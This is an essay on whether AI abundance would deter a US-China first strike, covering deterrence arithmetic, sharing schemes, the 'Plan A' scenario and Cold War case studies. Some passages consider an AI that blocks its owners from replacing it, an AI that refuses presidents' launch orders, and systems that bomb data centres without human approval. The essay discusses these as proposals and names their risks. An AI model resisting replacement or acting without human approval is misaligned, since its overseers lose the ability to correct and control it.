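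Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make this period safer. In the volume on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before general AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities. A faster and more open race could therefore be more stable. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks racing is dangerous, partly because it encourages developers to neglect safety. Faster progress would bring the wealth sooner, but in Powell's model the more sudden shift in power would make war more likely.

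Good information can give a laggard a reason to delay. Suppose it doesn't trust the leader, but could wait a year to find out whether the leader was about to gain the power to subordinate it. Waiting would reduce the chance of a successful attack from 30 to 20 per cent. If the danger turned out to be real, the laggard would attack, which would then be worth −80. If not, the laggard's position would stay as it is today. On these assumptions, it should attack at once only if it is already more than 87.5 per cent sure that the danger is real. If the year's delay would remove any chance of a successful attack, the threshold falls to 70 per cent.

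Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm an AI race in its early stages, when it shows that neither side is ready to deploy. But if the state that was behind later learned that its rival was close to success, it might rush out an unsafe AI system of its own or conclude that this was its last chance to attack. Delaney thinks an attack on American soil would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

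The leader would know this, and might strike because it expected the laggard to. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but can't be sure the other won't shoot them in the back. He doubts that this fear alone has caused many wars, since states have often lived peacefully for years with the same weapons. In his chapter on AI, however, he considers the fear a more likely route to a nuclear first strike than a calm decision to disarm a rival. A president who wanted only a fair share of a much richer world might still strike first in a crisis, after a report that China was preparing to launch.

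## Whether a promise to share could be believed

An American president who wanted to stop China from attacking out of fear could promise it a permanent share of what AI produces. China could believe the promise only if it could make America regret breaking it, even after America had pulled far ahead.

### Sharing wealth and sharing power

Benefit sharing means giving a rival part of the wealth that AI produces, for example through annual payments or cheap access to AI services. Power sharing means giving the rival some control over AI and its military uses. A rival that receives only payments depends on the goodwill of the state that leads in AI, because a state that can disarm its rival can also stop paying it.

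Rapid growth makes payments even less reassuring. Suppose the world economy doubles every year and America promises China a fixed share of output for ten years. If America stopped paying after five years, China would have received only 3 per cent of the promised total, because nearly all the output would come in the last five years.

Wealth can still turn into power if it arrives early enough. China could spend the first payments on submarines or its own data centres. Some forms of payment are also harder to take back than others. America could cancel China's access to an American AI service within minutes, but it would have to bomb or invade to deprive China of a chip factory on Chinese soil.

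### How much punishment a deal needs

The laggard's threat can deter the leader from breaking a deal even if punishment isn't certain. Breaking a deal is a gamble much like a first strike, so the formula for the required probability of success also gives how likely punishment has to be. If a leader should strike only when its chance of success is above 93.5 per cent, it should keep a deal when the chance of punishment is above 6.5 per cent.

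The table gives the lowest chance of punishment at which a leader should keep its word after thousandfold growth. As before, the leader has half the total if it keeps the deal and 90 per cent if it gets away with breaking it.

| What punishment would leave the leader | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's combined output | 6.5% | 44% |
| A tenth of its peacetime share | 20% | 47% |
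| Half of its peacetime share | 46% | 62% |

With logarithmic value and no growth, the figure in the top row would be 27 per cent. Abundance therefore makes even an unreliable threat of nuclear retaliation much more effective. It doesn't strengthen the threat of a punishment that takes a fixed fraction of the leader's wealth, because the figures in the other two rows are the same however rich the world becomes. Destroying a leader's computers would probably do less lasting harm than destroying its cities, so the leader would have to think it much more likely for the threat to work.

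### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new laboratory, which would recruit the best researchers from each country. It would train one model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the computing power for running finished models roughly equally, because otherwise China might have the same model as America but be able to run only a tiny fraction as many copies.

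They prefer a laboratory to a ban because a state that renounces advanced AI loses the medicines and income it would have brought, whereas scrapping missiles frees money for things like hospitals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour a halt anyway, to avoid risks that include human extinction. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training but keep today's safe applications available. A halt would stop the leader from extending its lead, but it would also postpone the wealth that is supposed to make sharing attractive.

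A leader could give its rival a copy of its latest model at almost no cost, because a model is software. But Goldstein and Salib recognise that the leader might build a better model in secret and share an inferior one. They propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that anyone with its models already has the most advanced ones. Each government would still have its own engineers, though, and some of them would know the laboratory's methods. The proposal includes no inspections to detect a secret project, and if AI research had begun to speed itself up, a project that started level with the laboratory might pull well ahead before anyone noticed.

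If America cheated, China would still have what its researchers had learned at the laboratory and any computers on its own territory. It could use the computers to defend itself, which might be enough to make cheating unattractive, but the laboratory wouldn't give it any new way to punish America. However, if America already knew how to disarm China when it agreed to split the computing power, it could later take back China's half.

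### Plan A and its exposed data centres

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published the most detailed proposal so far, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In Plan A, its preferred course, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. AI then improves slowly enough that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Neither side would have to take the other's word for how many AI chips it owns. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how inspectors would find almost all the world's AI chips within a year. Large buyers and sellers would declare their transactions, and inspectors would then account for every company with more than about 2,800 top-end chips. They would be unable to trace where about 1 per cent of sales went. Satellite images would reveal half of those chips, and governments would offer money and amnesty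 for the rest. Meanwhile, companies would stop training new models, and each side would install devices in the other's data centres to confirm this.

When research resumed, nearly all of it would be public. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that inspectors from America, China and perhaps Singapore or Switzerland would monitor the new research data centres and publish what went on there. Someone might still cheat, and the project gives a secret programme about a 10 per cent chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of the debate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

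Plan A would share power much more evenly than money. American adults would receive $45,000 each in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people in other countries would get an average of $1,200 and then $9,000. According to Hamamoto, Plan A presents this split as a concession to political reality, not as fair. But rivals could read and copy the leader's research, and China would narrow the gap in computing power. By 2040 America would have 35 per cent of the world's total and China 20 per cent, compared with 80 and 8 per cent before the deal, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

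The plan also gives each side a way to punish the other. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival's military could easily reach them. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If America cheated, China could cut off the messages and destroy the buildings. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

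Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without this threat, but at greater risk. After a few years, the world might have a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. He guesses that if the deal then collapsed, the final race to superintelligence would go about ten times faster, so a one-year race would take five weeks. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, uses a higher estimate from the same project and gets about two weeks by 2033, and perhaps a single day by 2040. Destroying the new data centres is supposed to put both sides roughly back where they started.

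### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

China would first have to notice that America had cheated. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether the evidence pointed to an illegal AI project, as a critic points out in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. Davidson adds that a delay of a few days could leave China too late to stop the project. By then America might have finished its work or copied its models to another site.

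He worries most that China would know America had cheated and still do nothing. Nuclear deterrence works because each side spares the other's cities for fear of losing its own. The same fear would lead China to spare America's data centres, but Plan A depends on China destroying them if America cheats. Destroying them would not restore the balance either, because each country would keep a reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. America would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much, so an American leader might even welcome the punishment.

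Abundance makes the threat of punishment harder to believe. Destroying data centres would achieve little if America could quickly build more, so China would have to destroy America's chip factories and robots too. Plan A puts these in special zones within the rival's reach, but Davidson thinks that in practice most of the physical economy would be destroyed along with them. The AI Futures Project expects world output to grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. Both a leader considering cheating and a laggard deciding whether to punish a suspected violation have good reason not to gamble with that much wealth. If the leader saw a 10 per cent chance of punishment, and expected punishment to leave it with a tenth of its peacetime share, it would do better on average to cheat, whether it valued resources logarithmically or linearly.

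Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres would also tempt each side to strike first in a crisis. Missile submarines help keep the peace because they can survive an attack. Data centres can't, so a false alarm might start a rush to destroy or capture as many of them as possible. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that data centres are often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely costly to protect from physical attack.

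The comparison with nuclear forces overstates the danger in one respect. Destroying an enemy's missiles prevents it from firing them, but America could still bomb Chinese data centres in Canada after losing its own in Mongolia. Neither side would gain much by striking first unless its rival's armed forces needed those data centres to fight. Capturing the chips would be more tempting, because China would have a vast stock of them next door to the United States. Hamamoto writes that if the deal collapsed, America and Canada would try to seize the chips and China would destroy them to prevent it.

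Most disputes would be less clear-cut than a collapse. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is safe and American regulators don't, so the two countries' leaders argue and threaten each other by phone until they agree on a ban. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes before someone considers wrecking the other side's economy. Leaders might also use that power for unrelated reasons. If China decided its economy could manage without AI better than America's could, it might start the destruction to get ahead.

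Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that the plan would improve on the present situation even without one. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compared the plan to cooperation during the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact and planned together. But those officials had a common enemy, and their cooperation didn't last long after its defeat.

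Terms that reassured the laggard might also be unacceptable to the leader. Friedman expects Washington to reject a deal that helped Chinese companies catch up, and Beijing to see a deal that preserved America's lead as a form of containment. Davidson shares some of Washington's concern, because if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has now. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but argues that states often find them when there is a lot to gain. The scenario puts the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent. By Friedman's account, it also gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years.

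### Rules inside the leader's AI

Delaney suggests a possible restraint that would stay in place as the leading country grew stronger. America could add a rule to the specification that governs its AI's behaviour, forbidding the AI to help overthrow foreign governments. The AI would also have to block any attempt to create a new AI without the rule. If the armed forces relied on AI for most of their work, a president's order to conquer China might not be carried out.

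China would have trouble checking that the rule had shaped the AI's training, that the training had worked and that America had no other capable model without the rule. Plan A would require publishing all training records, which would make it much harder to build in a hidden exception. The rule would also have to cover more than overthrowing governments. An AI that helped America find and disable China's nuclear weapons might not overthrow anyone, but America could then dictate terms without further help from the AI.

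The promise would last only if the AI could stop its owners from replacing it. This is also the hardest condition to accept, because owners who couldn't replace the AI might not be able to correct its other faults either. Delaney thinks America may be unwilling to accept such a tight constraint, and finds it hard to imagine anything America could do before gaining a decisive advantage that would still bind it afterwards. If the rule failed, China would be no better able to punish America than if the rule had never existed.

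### Treaties with an AI arbiter

An AI that neither state controlled might be able to settle disputes and punish cheating. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that if both sides understood such a system and gave it enough authority, they could make commitments that are impossible today because no higher power can enforce them. AI could also act as a trusted arms inspector, confirming that a state was complying without revealing much else about its weapons.

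Davidson suggests a more drastic use of AI, in which highly reliable systems could bomb a cheat's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove any doubt about whether leaders would carry out the threat, but also the delay in which someone might notice a mistake. If the system had a 1 per cent chance each year of attacking over a false alarm, the chance of such an attack within ten years would be almost 10 per cent.

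Plan A eventually goes further. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that governments would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI around 2040, once they were very certain that it shared human values. Presidents would still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse an order to launch an unjustified war. A laggard that accepted this would give up its own power to punish a breach and rely on the AI to prevent one. But the leader would probably know best how to hide a flaw in such a system.

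States would also need some other guarantee until they had an arbiter they could trust. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* says current AI is far from filling that role, and predicts that the risk of war will rise before suitable systems exist. In Plan A, 11 years pass between the first agreement and the handover. America's START treaties with Moscow limited nuclear weapons for decades, but Alexander notes that the last of them expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

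### A nuclear deterrent the leader leaves alone

China can already punish America with its nuclear weapons, and a deal could be built around leaving them in place. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. States can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks so that cyberattacks can't reach them. An attacker might use tiny drones to jam the missiles' launch mechanisms, but some missiles would probably still work, potentially with dozens of warheads.

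America could strengthen this guarantee by agreeing not to fill the oceans with sensors or build a large missile shield. China could check whether America kept that agreement, but not whether American AI was searching old satellite images for Chinese missile launchers. China would therefore be wise to spend some of its early share on decoys and submarines.

Nuclear weapons are much less useful for protecting a share of the wealth. If America cut its payments by a few per cent each year, no single cut would be worth a nuclear war, and America would know it. North Korea's weapons have helped it stay independent but haven't made it rich.

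A state that is behind in AI could respond to lesser breaches with sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from seeking sole control of advanced AI by threatening to disable the projects involved. This arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, needs no treaty. Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that America would back down if China did attack in this way. But nobody has defined what would justify an attack, so America could expand its AI projects gradually without ever giving China an obvious reason to act.

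A leader that wanted to reassure its rival could leave its AI somewhat exposed. Delaney lists two ways to do this: building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what it was doing. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and other states to steal the models.

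The table compares the proposals by whether the laggard would keep the power to punish a breach.

| Proposal | What the laggard gets | How the leader could cheat | Could the laggard punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual payments | Income | Stop paying | No, unless it has spent the money on its own defence |
| Joint laboratory | Knowledge, models and computing power | Build a better model in secret | Not directly, but it could defend itself better |
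| Plan A | Published research, more computing power and a hold over the leader's data centres | Train AI in secret, then move it elsewhere | Yes, at enormous cost to itself |
| Rules inside the leader's AI | A limit on what the leader can do | Retrain or replace the AI | No |
| AI arbiter | A neutral judge | Tamper with the judge | Only through the judge |
| Surviving nuclear weapons | Protection from conquest | Find and disable the weapons in secret | Yes, but only for a threat to its survival |
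| Threat of sabotage | A way to slow the leader down | Harden or hide its data centres | Yes, at some risk of a wider war |

Only nuclear weapons combine a very severe punishment with a good chance that the laggard would carry it out, and that chance is good only if the laggard's survival is at stake. The other measures work best alongside a nuclear deterrent. A laggard that couldn't be conquered could accept a joint laboratory or a stream of payments without risking everything on the leader's honesty, and abundance would make even a modest share worth having.

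### Where American policy stands

American policy in 2026 has been far from an equal split of computing power. Mowshowitz describes it as letting OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead at full speed while making at least some attempt to deny China chips. That attempt has been inconsistent, since Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, according to Forethought. But selling China some chips still falls far short of offering it half of the world's best AI hardware.

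Some of the AI industry supports restraint. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. China could then see whether America was willing to slow down before making any commitment of its own, though a later president could repeal the rules.

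## What past decisions about striking first show

No leader has ever had to choose between a thousandfold increase in wealth and a real chance of disarming a nuclear rival. American presidents considered attacking the Soviet Union or China several times between 1945 and 1964 but never did. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 depended heavily on trade with countries they went on to fight.

These cases can't settle whether abundance would restrain a leader, because past leaders could only expect ordinary growth. The American economy took about 18 years to double after 1950. By the formula for the required probability of success, a leader with logarithmic values who expects one doubling should demand an 80 per cent chance, up from 73 per cent without it. A president who reasoned as Drexler recommends would therefore hardly have behaved differently from one who ignored growth. The cases are better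 evidence of what leaders feared and hoped for, and of whether they considered prosperity.

### The American monopoly

Until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States could have attacked it without risking nuclear retaliation. The online essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that some eminent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured using that advantage before it disappeared. The military historian Gentile writes in *Planning for Preventive War* (2000) that the idea became widespread and influenced American planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because many Americans believed their country should never strike first.

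Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to becoming policy. Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* describes officials who expected the American lead to run out soon. A roundtable on his work from H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of diplomatic historians, notes his view that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars think.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders held back from attacking the Soviet Union because they doubted the public would tolerate it, didn't want another war and didn't want to be the aggressor. They also had good military reasons. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported on a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet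 industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or prevent the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. So the American monopoly on nuclear weapons fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

During these years the United States also offered to share power and wealth. In 1946 it proposed handing control of atomic energy to an international authority, but it would give up its bombs only once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A year later the United States invited the Soviet Union to discuss joining the Marshall Plan, which eventually gave Europe about $13 billion. Stalin refused because he feared that American aid would loosen his hold on Eastern Europe. American officials had mostly hoped he would refuse, so the offer was a poor test of benefit sharing. Still, a laggard may see the leader's money as a danger in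 itself, and Drexler's arithmetic doesn't include that risk.

After the Soviet test, the argument for attacking early became stronger. *NSC 68*, a 1950 National Security Council policy paper for President Truman, warned that the Soviet Union might be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years, and that surprise would be a very great advantage at the start of an atomic war. By June of that year, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them.

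*NSC 68* nevertheless rejected preventive war. It argued that an attack was unlikely to make the Kremlin give in and that Soviet forces would probably dominate most of Europe and Asia afterwards. It also said many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the administration quickly disowned his speech.

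*NSC 68* treated prosperity as a source of military strength. It recommended a large military build-up because the Second World War had shown that the American economy could produce huge quantities of weapons while civilians still lived well. The prospect of growth made it easier to wait rather than strike first, because the country could afford to arm itself in the meantime.

### Eisenhower and the cost of waiting

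In 1953, when military spending took about 14 per cent of American output, President Eisenhower worried that a permanent arms race would ruin the economy. That September he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost might eventually drive America into war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country would have to consider whether its "duty to future generations" required it to start a war at the best available moment.

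Eisenhower's concern for prosperity gave him a reason to think about attacking as well as a reason to seek peace. His situation was close to the one in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, where a permanent victory is attractive because the winner can stop paying for weapons.

Eisenhower decided against a preventive war with the Soviet Union. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. That June, Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without government or communications and full of starving people. By the end of the year, official policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

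Eisenhower was asking what victory would be worth. The earlier arithmetic also shows that even a certain victory is not worth pursuing if the war would destroy too much of the economy, and he seems to have reached that conclusion without expecting unusual growth.

### Berlin, 1961

The clearest American study of a disarming strike came during the crisis over West Berlin, which the Soviet Union was threatening to cut off from the West. The American Prospect (1994) describes American nuclear forces at the time as vastly superior, with more than 3,400 deliverable bombs. After a briefing on 20 July 1961 about the likely death toll in a nuclear war, President Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race" (National Security Archive, *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked*, 2014).

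The US war plan in 1961 would have sent almost everything at once against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, proposed an alternative in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). He wanted Kennedy to have the option of a small surprise attack on Soviet bombers and long-range missiles if fighting over Berlin went badly.

| | Existing war plan | Kaysen's proposal |
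|---|---|---|
| **Attacking force** | About 2,300 aircraft and missiles | 55 bombers in the first wave, of which 41 had to reach their targets |
| **Aim points** | 1,077, including cities | 88, all military |
| **Expected Soviet deaths** | 54% of the population | Probably 500,000 to 1 million from the first raid |
| **Expected American losses** | At least 16 million casualties | From none to many millions, depending on what survived |

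Kaysen thought there was "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". Kennedy had reason to be wary of such language. Earlier that year the Joint Chiefs had said that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance", and the officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. The invasion was a disaster. A president applying the formula with logarithmic values would have wanted a 73 per cent chance of success.

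The figures in Kaysen's memorandum also show how far the United States was from a splendid first strike. Planners estimated that the existing plan had, on average, an 87 per cent chance of exploding at least one weapon on each aim point. If the same rate had applied to Kaysen's 88 aim points, about 11 would have escaped. If each attempt had also been independent, the chance of hitting every one would have been roughly one in 200,000. Kaysen hoped that later attacks would destroy what the first wave missed, and that the Soviet Union would spare American cities in order to save its own.

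If it didn't, even a few large weapons could kill between 5 and 13 million Americans, or 3 to 7 per cent of the population, mostly because New York and Chicago were so densely populated. In the earlier example, a planner with logarithmic values should accept the deaths of up to 9 per cent of the population if victory made each survivor 1.8 times as rich. But nobody expected to get rich by winning a war over Berlin. The United States wanted to keep its access to West Berlin and show its allies that it would keep its promises.

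Kaysen also criticised military planners for measuring victory in relative terms. He wrote that, by their reasoning, America would win if it lost 30 per cent of its people and the communist countries lost 60 per cent. A leader who thought this way would give little weight to how much richer peace might make both sides.

Kennedy took the proposal seriously enough to send questions to his generals. According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), he asked whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether the war plan could leave out China and Soviet cities. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, recommended striking first if nuclear war became inevitable, once America had found the main Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles and was told five to ten minutes if they were fuelled and on alert, but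 up to three hours if they were on routine standby.

The proposal then lapsed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs defended the existing plan, and in October Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement on Berlin. Burr concludes that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons than in Kaysen's plan. Two years later a government study found that the United States would suffer terrible losses in a full nuclear war even if it attacked first, and Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*.

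Doubt about success and horror at the likely deaths are enough to explain American restraint during the Berlin crisis. Although Kaysen was an economist, he weighed bombers, targets and casualties, not the economic growth a war would interrupt.

### China's first bomb

China was a much easier target because it had no nuclear weapons yet and could not have retaliated against American cities. Attacking its nuclear plants would have been a preventive attack, not a first strike. Kennedy was interested, and Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that he talked about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the plants. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help, but Khrushchev refused.

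Most of the case against attacking came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. His 1963 study argued that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia, because America could devastate China but China couldn't do the same to America. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and to want the bomb mainly as protection against attack.

In April 1964 Johnson compared four ways of attacking the plants: an American air raid, a Taiwanese air raid, sabotage by agents inside China, and a parachute landing by about 100 Taiwanese commandos. Success would remove an immediate reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build nuclear weapons. But the United States might not know where all the plants were. Even a successful attack would probably delay the programme by only four or five years, after which China might rebuild underground. China could also retaliate against Taiwan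 or American bases, and much of the world would blame the United States.

McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, was still attracted to the use of force. But by September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by America alone, according to a memorandum summarised in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). Johnson faced an election in November and wanted to avoid war with China. The Chinese tested their bomb on 16 October.

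The test showed that Robert Johnson had been right to worry about missed targets. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, but China had used enriched uranium. A raid focused on the suspected source of plutonium might have left the real programme largely intact. Burr and Richelson judge that Johnson's forecast of Chinese caution also proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears.

Nobody in these debates seems to have argued that America should refrain from attacking China because both countries would one day get rich. Both did get rich, and by 2022 they were trading about $690 billion of goods a year. An attack in 1964 might have prevented much of this trade, but officials had no reason to expect it with a country that had just suffered a catastrophic famine. Peace can bring enormous benefits that don't influence the decision whether to attack, because nobody foresees them.

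Fear also stands out in the broader record of attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied pairs of countries year by year from 1941 to 2000, counting attacks on nuclear facilities and cases where a government seriously considered one. Both were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the one with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were far apart. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 fit this pattern.

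The study offers little evidence on whether wealth restrains attackers, and its targets didn't have nuclear weapons. But its results suggest that a leader's view of a rival strongly affects the decision to strike. A president who thought China was hostile and planning to dominate the world would probably find a strike more attractive than Drexler's table implies, because peace would seem less safe.

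### Morality and public opinion

Moral objections to attacking first appear repeatedly in American documents. An essay on Bunk, an American history website, argues that the leading figures in Cold War foreign policy thought preventive war fundamentally un-American. Truman said in 1950 that such wars were a weapon of dictators. But Eisenhower and Kennedy both privately considered attacking first, so moral objections evidently didn't end discussion. They probably mattered most when leaders already doubted that an attack would work.

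Survey experiments suggest that the public's moral objections may be weaker than leaders have assumed. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, about a fifth preferred to use nuclear weapons. When nuclear weapons were twice as likely to work, about half did.

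In a survey scenario from Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), America was at war with Iran and could either invade, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Most respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill 2 million, just under half supported using it, but nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president used it.

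People answering a survey know that nobody will die, and neither scenario involved an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The lack of a nuclear-armed enemy makes the experiments less informative about deterrence between America and China, but more relevant to a strike that seemed certain to disarm China. If AI appeared to remove the danger of retaliation, a president could not count on the public to object. The researchers didn't tell participants in either experiment that they would soon be much richer if peace lasted, so we don't know whether that would change their answers.

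### Trading partners at war

Germany in 1914 is evidence against the view that prosperity prevents war. Britain was the largest buyer of German goods, and Russia was Germany's second-largest supplier, after the United States. Prominent Germans told their leaders that Germany had more to gain by waiting. In 1911 the industrialist Hugo Stinnes said that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. In June 1914, about a week before the assassination that led to the war, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked the banker Max Warburg whether it might be better to attack than to wait. Warburg recalled replying that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace.

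The army's leaders were comparing Germany with Russia, which was building railways and enlarging its army. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, argued that spring that Russia would be too strong within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. He may have been right about Russian strength even though Warburg was probably right about German wealth, since a country can grow richer every year and still fall behind its most dangerous rival.

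In *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether trade keeps the peace depends less on how much countries trade today than on how much their leaders expect to trade in future. A country that depends on imports will value peace if it expects to keep buying them. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, its dependence makes it vulnerable, and war may look better than slow decline.

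Copeland argues that German leaders feared Britain, France and Russia would close their empires to German trade while Germany needed more and more foreign food and ore. Stinnes and Warburg were more optimistic, so businessmen and generals may have had different expectations. Copeland's later book, *The Origins of Major War* (2000), puts more weight on German fears of Russia's rise, which would have been a problem even with open markets.

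Japan fits his theory better. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in effect cut off the oil. The Japanese navy had enough for about two years of peace, and less in wartime. In November, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told a conference that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Japanese leaders knew that American industry was many times larger than theirs, and a government institute that simulated the war that summer had predicted defeat.

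They attacked anyway because they put a low value on peace. If a leader with logarithmic values expected peace to bring only a fifth of today's combined output instead of half, the probability of success required to justify a strike would fall from 73 to 32 per cent.

In November 1941 the United States offered to release Japan's assets and negotiate a trade agreement if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. To Japan's leaders this meant giving up an empire that many thousands had died for and trusting a country that had just cut off their oil. After losing the empire in 1945, Japan traded freely and its economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for almost two decades. Drexler could fairly say that peace would have made Japan far richer, but its leaders in 1941 didn't believe they would be allowed to prosper, and many of them wanted an empire more than wealth.

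Japan's position in 1941 resembles that of a laggard living on the leader's payments. Japan had little security because a rival could cut off its fuel supply at any time, and when that happened, Japan had a reason to attack while it still had fuel. By Copeland's reasoning, restrictions on selling AI chips to China could make a later promise of abundance harder to believe, whatever their military benefits. But Germany and Japan both hoped for a limited conventional war. Neither faced an enemy that could destroy its cities within hours, and a national leader today would know much more about the consequences of failure.

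### Wealth that an army can seize

Statistical studies of many countries give more support to the idea that wealth promotes peace. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992 and found fewer military disputes between those with open financial markets or similar foreign-policy interests. Economic development also reduced disputes, mainly those between neighbours over territory. Gartzke's explanation is that land adds little to a rich country's wealth, while skills and money are easier to attract than to conquer.

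Less encouragingly, Gartzke also found that development made fighting more likely between countries that were far apart, because rich countries can send forces further. Distant countries usually fight over policy, not land, and a dispute between America and China over who controls advanced AI would be a dispute of this kind. Gartzke's data also come from a period when the richest countries were mostly American allies, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace was due to wealth.

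Evidence from Colombia suggests that the source of wealth matters as much as the amount. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas compared towns that produced coffee or oil with towns that didn't, as world prices rose and fell between 1988 and 2005. Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent from 1997 to 2003, which led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks and 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee-growing town. Oil had the opposite effect, as a 137 per cent price rise between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by 14 per cent in the average oil-producing town.

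Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model predicts this pattern. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a higher price raises wages and gives young men a better option than fighting. Oil needs few workers but brings in money that armed groups can steal.

An economy run on machines would resemble oil production much more than coffee farming. It would also weaken Gartzke's reason for expecting rich countries to leave each other alone, because a captured robot factory might keep running, whereas skilled workers can flee a conqueror or refuse to cooperate.

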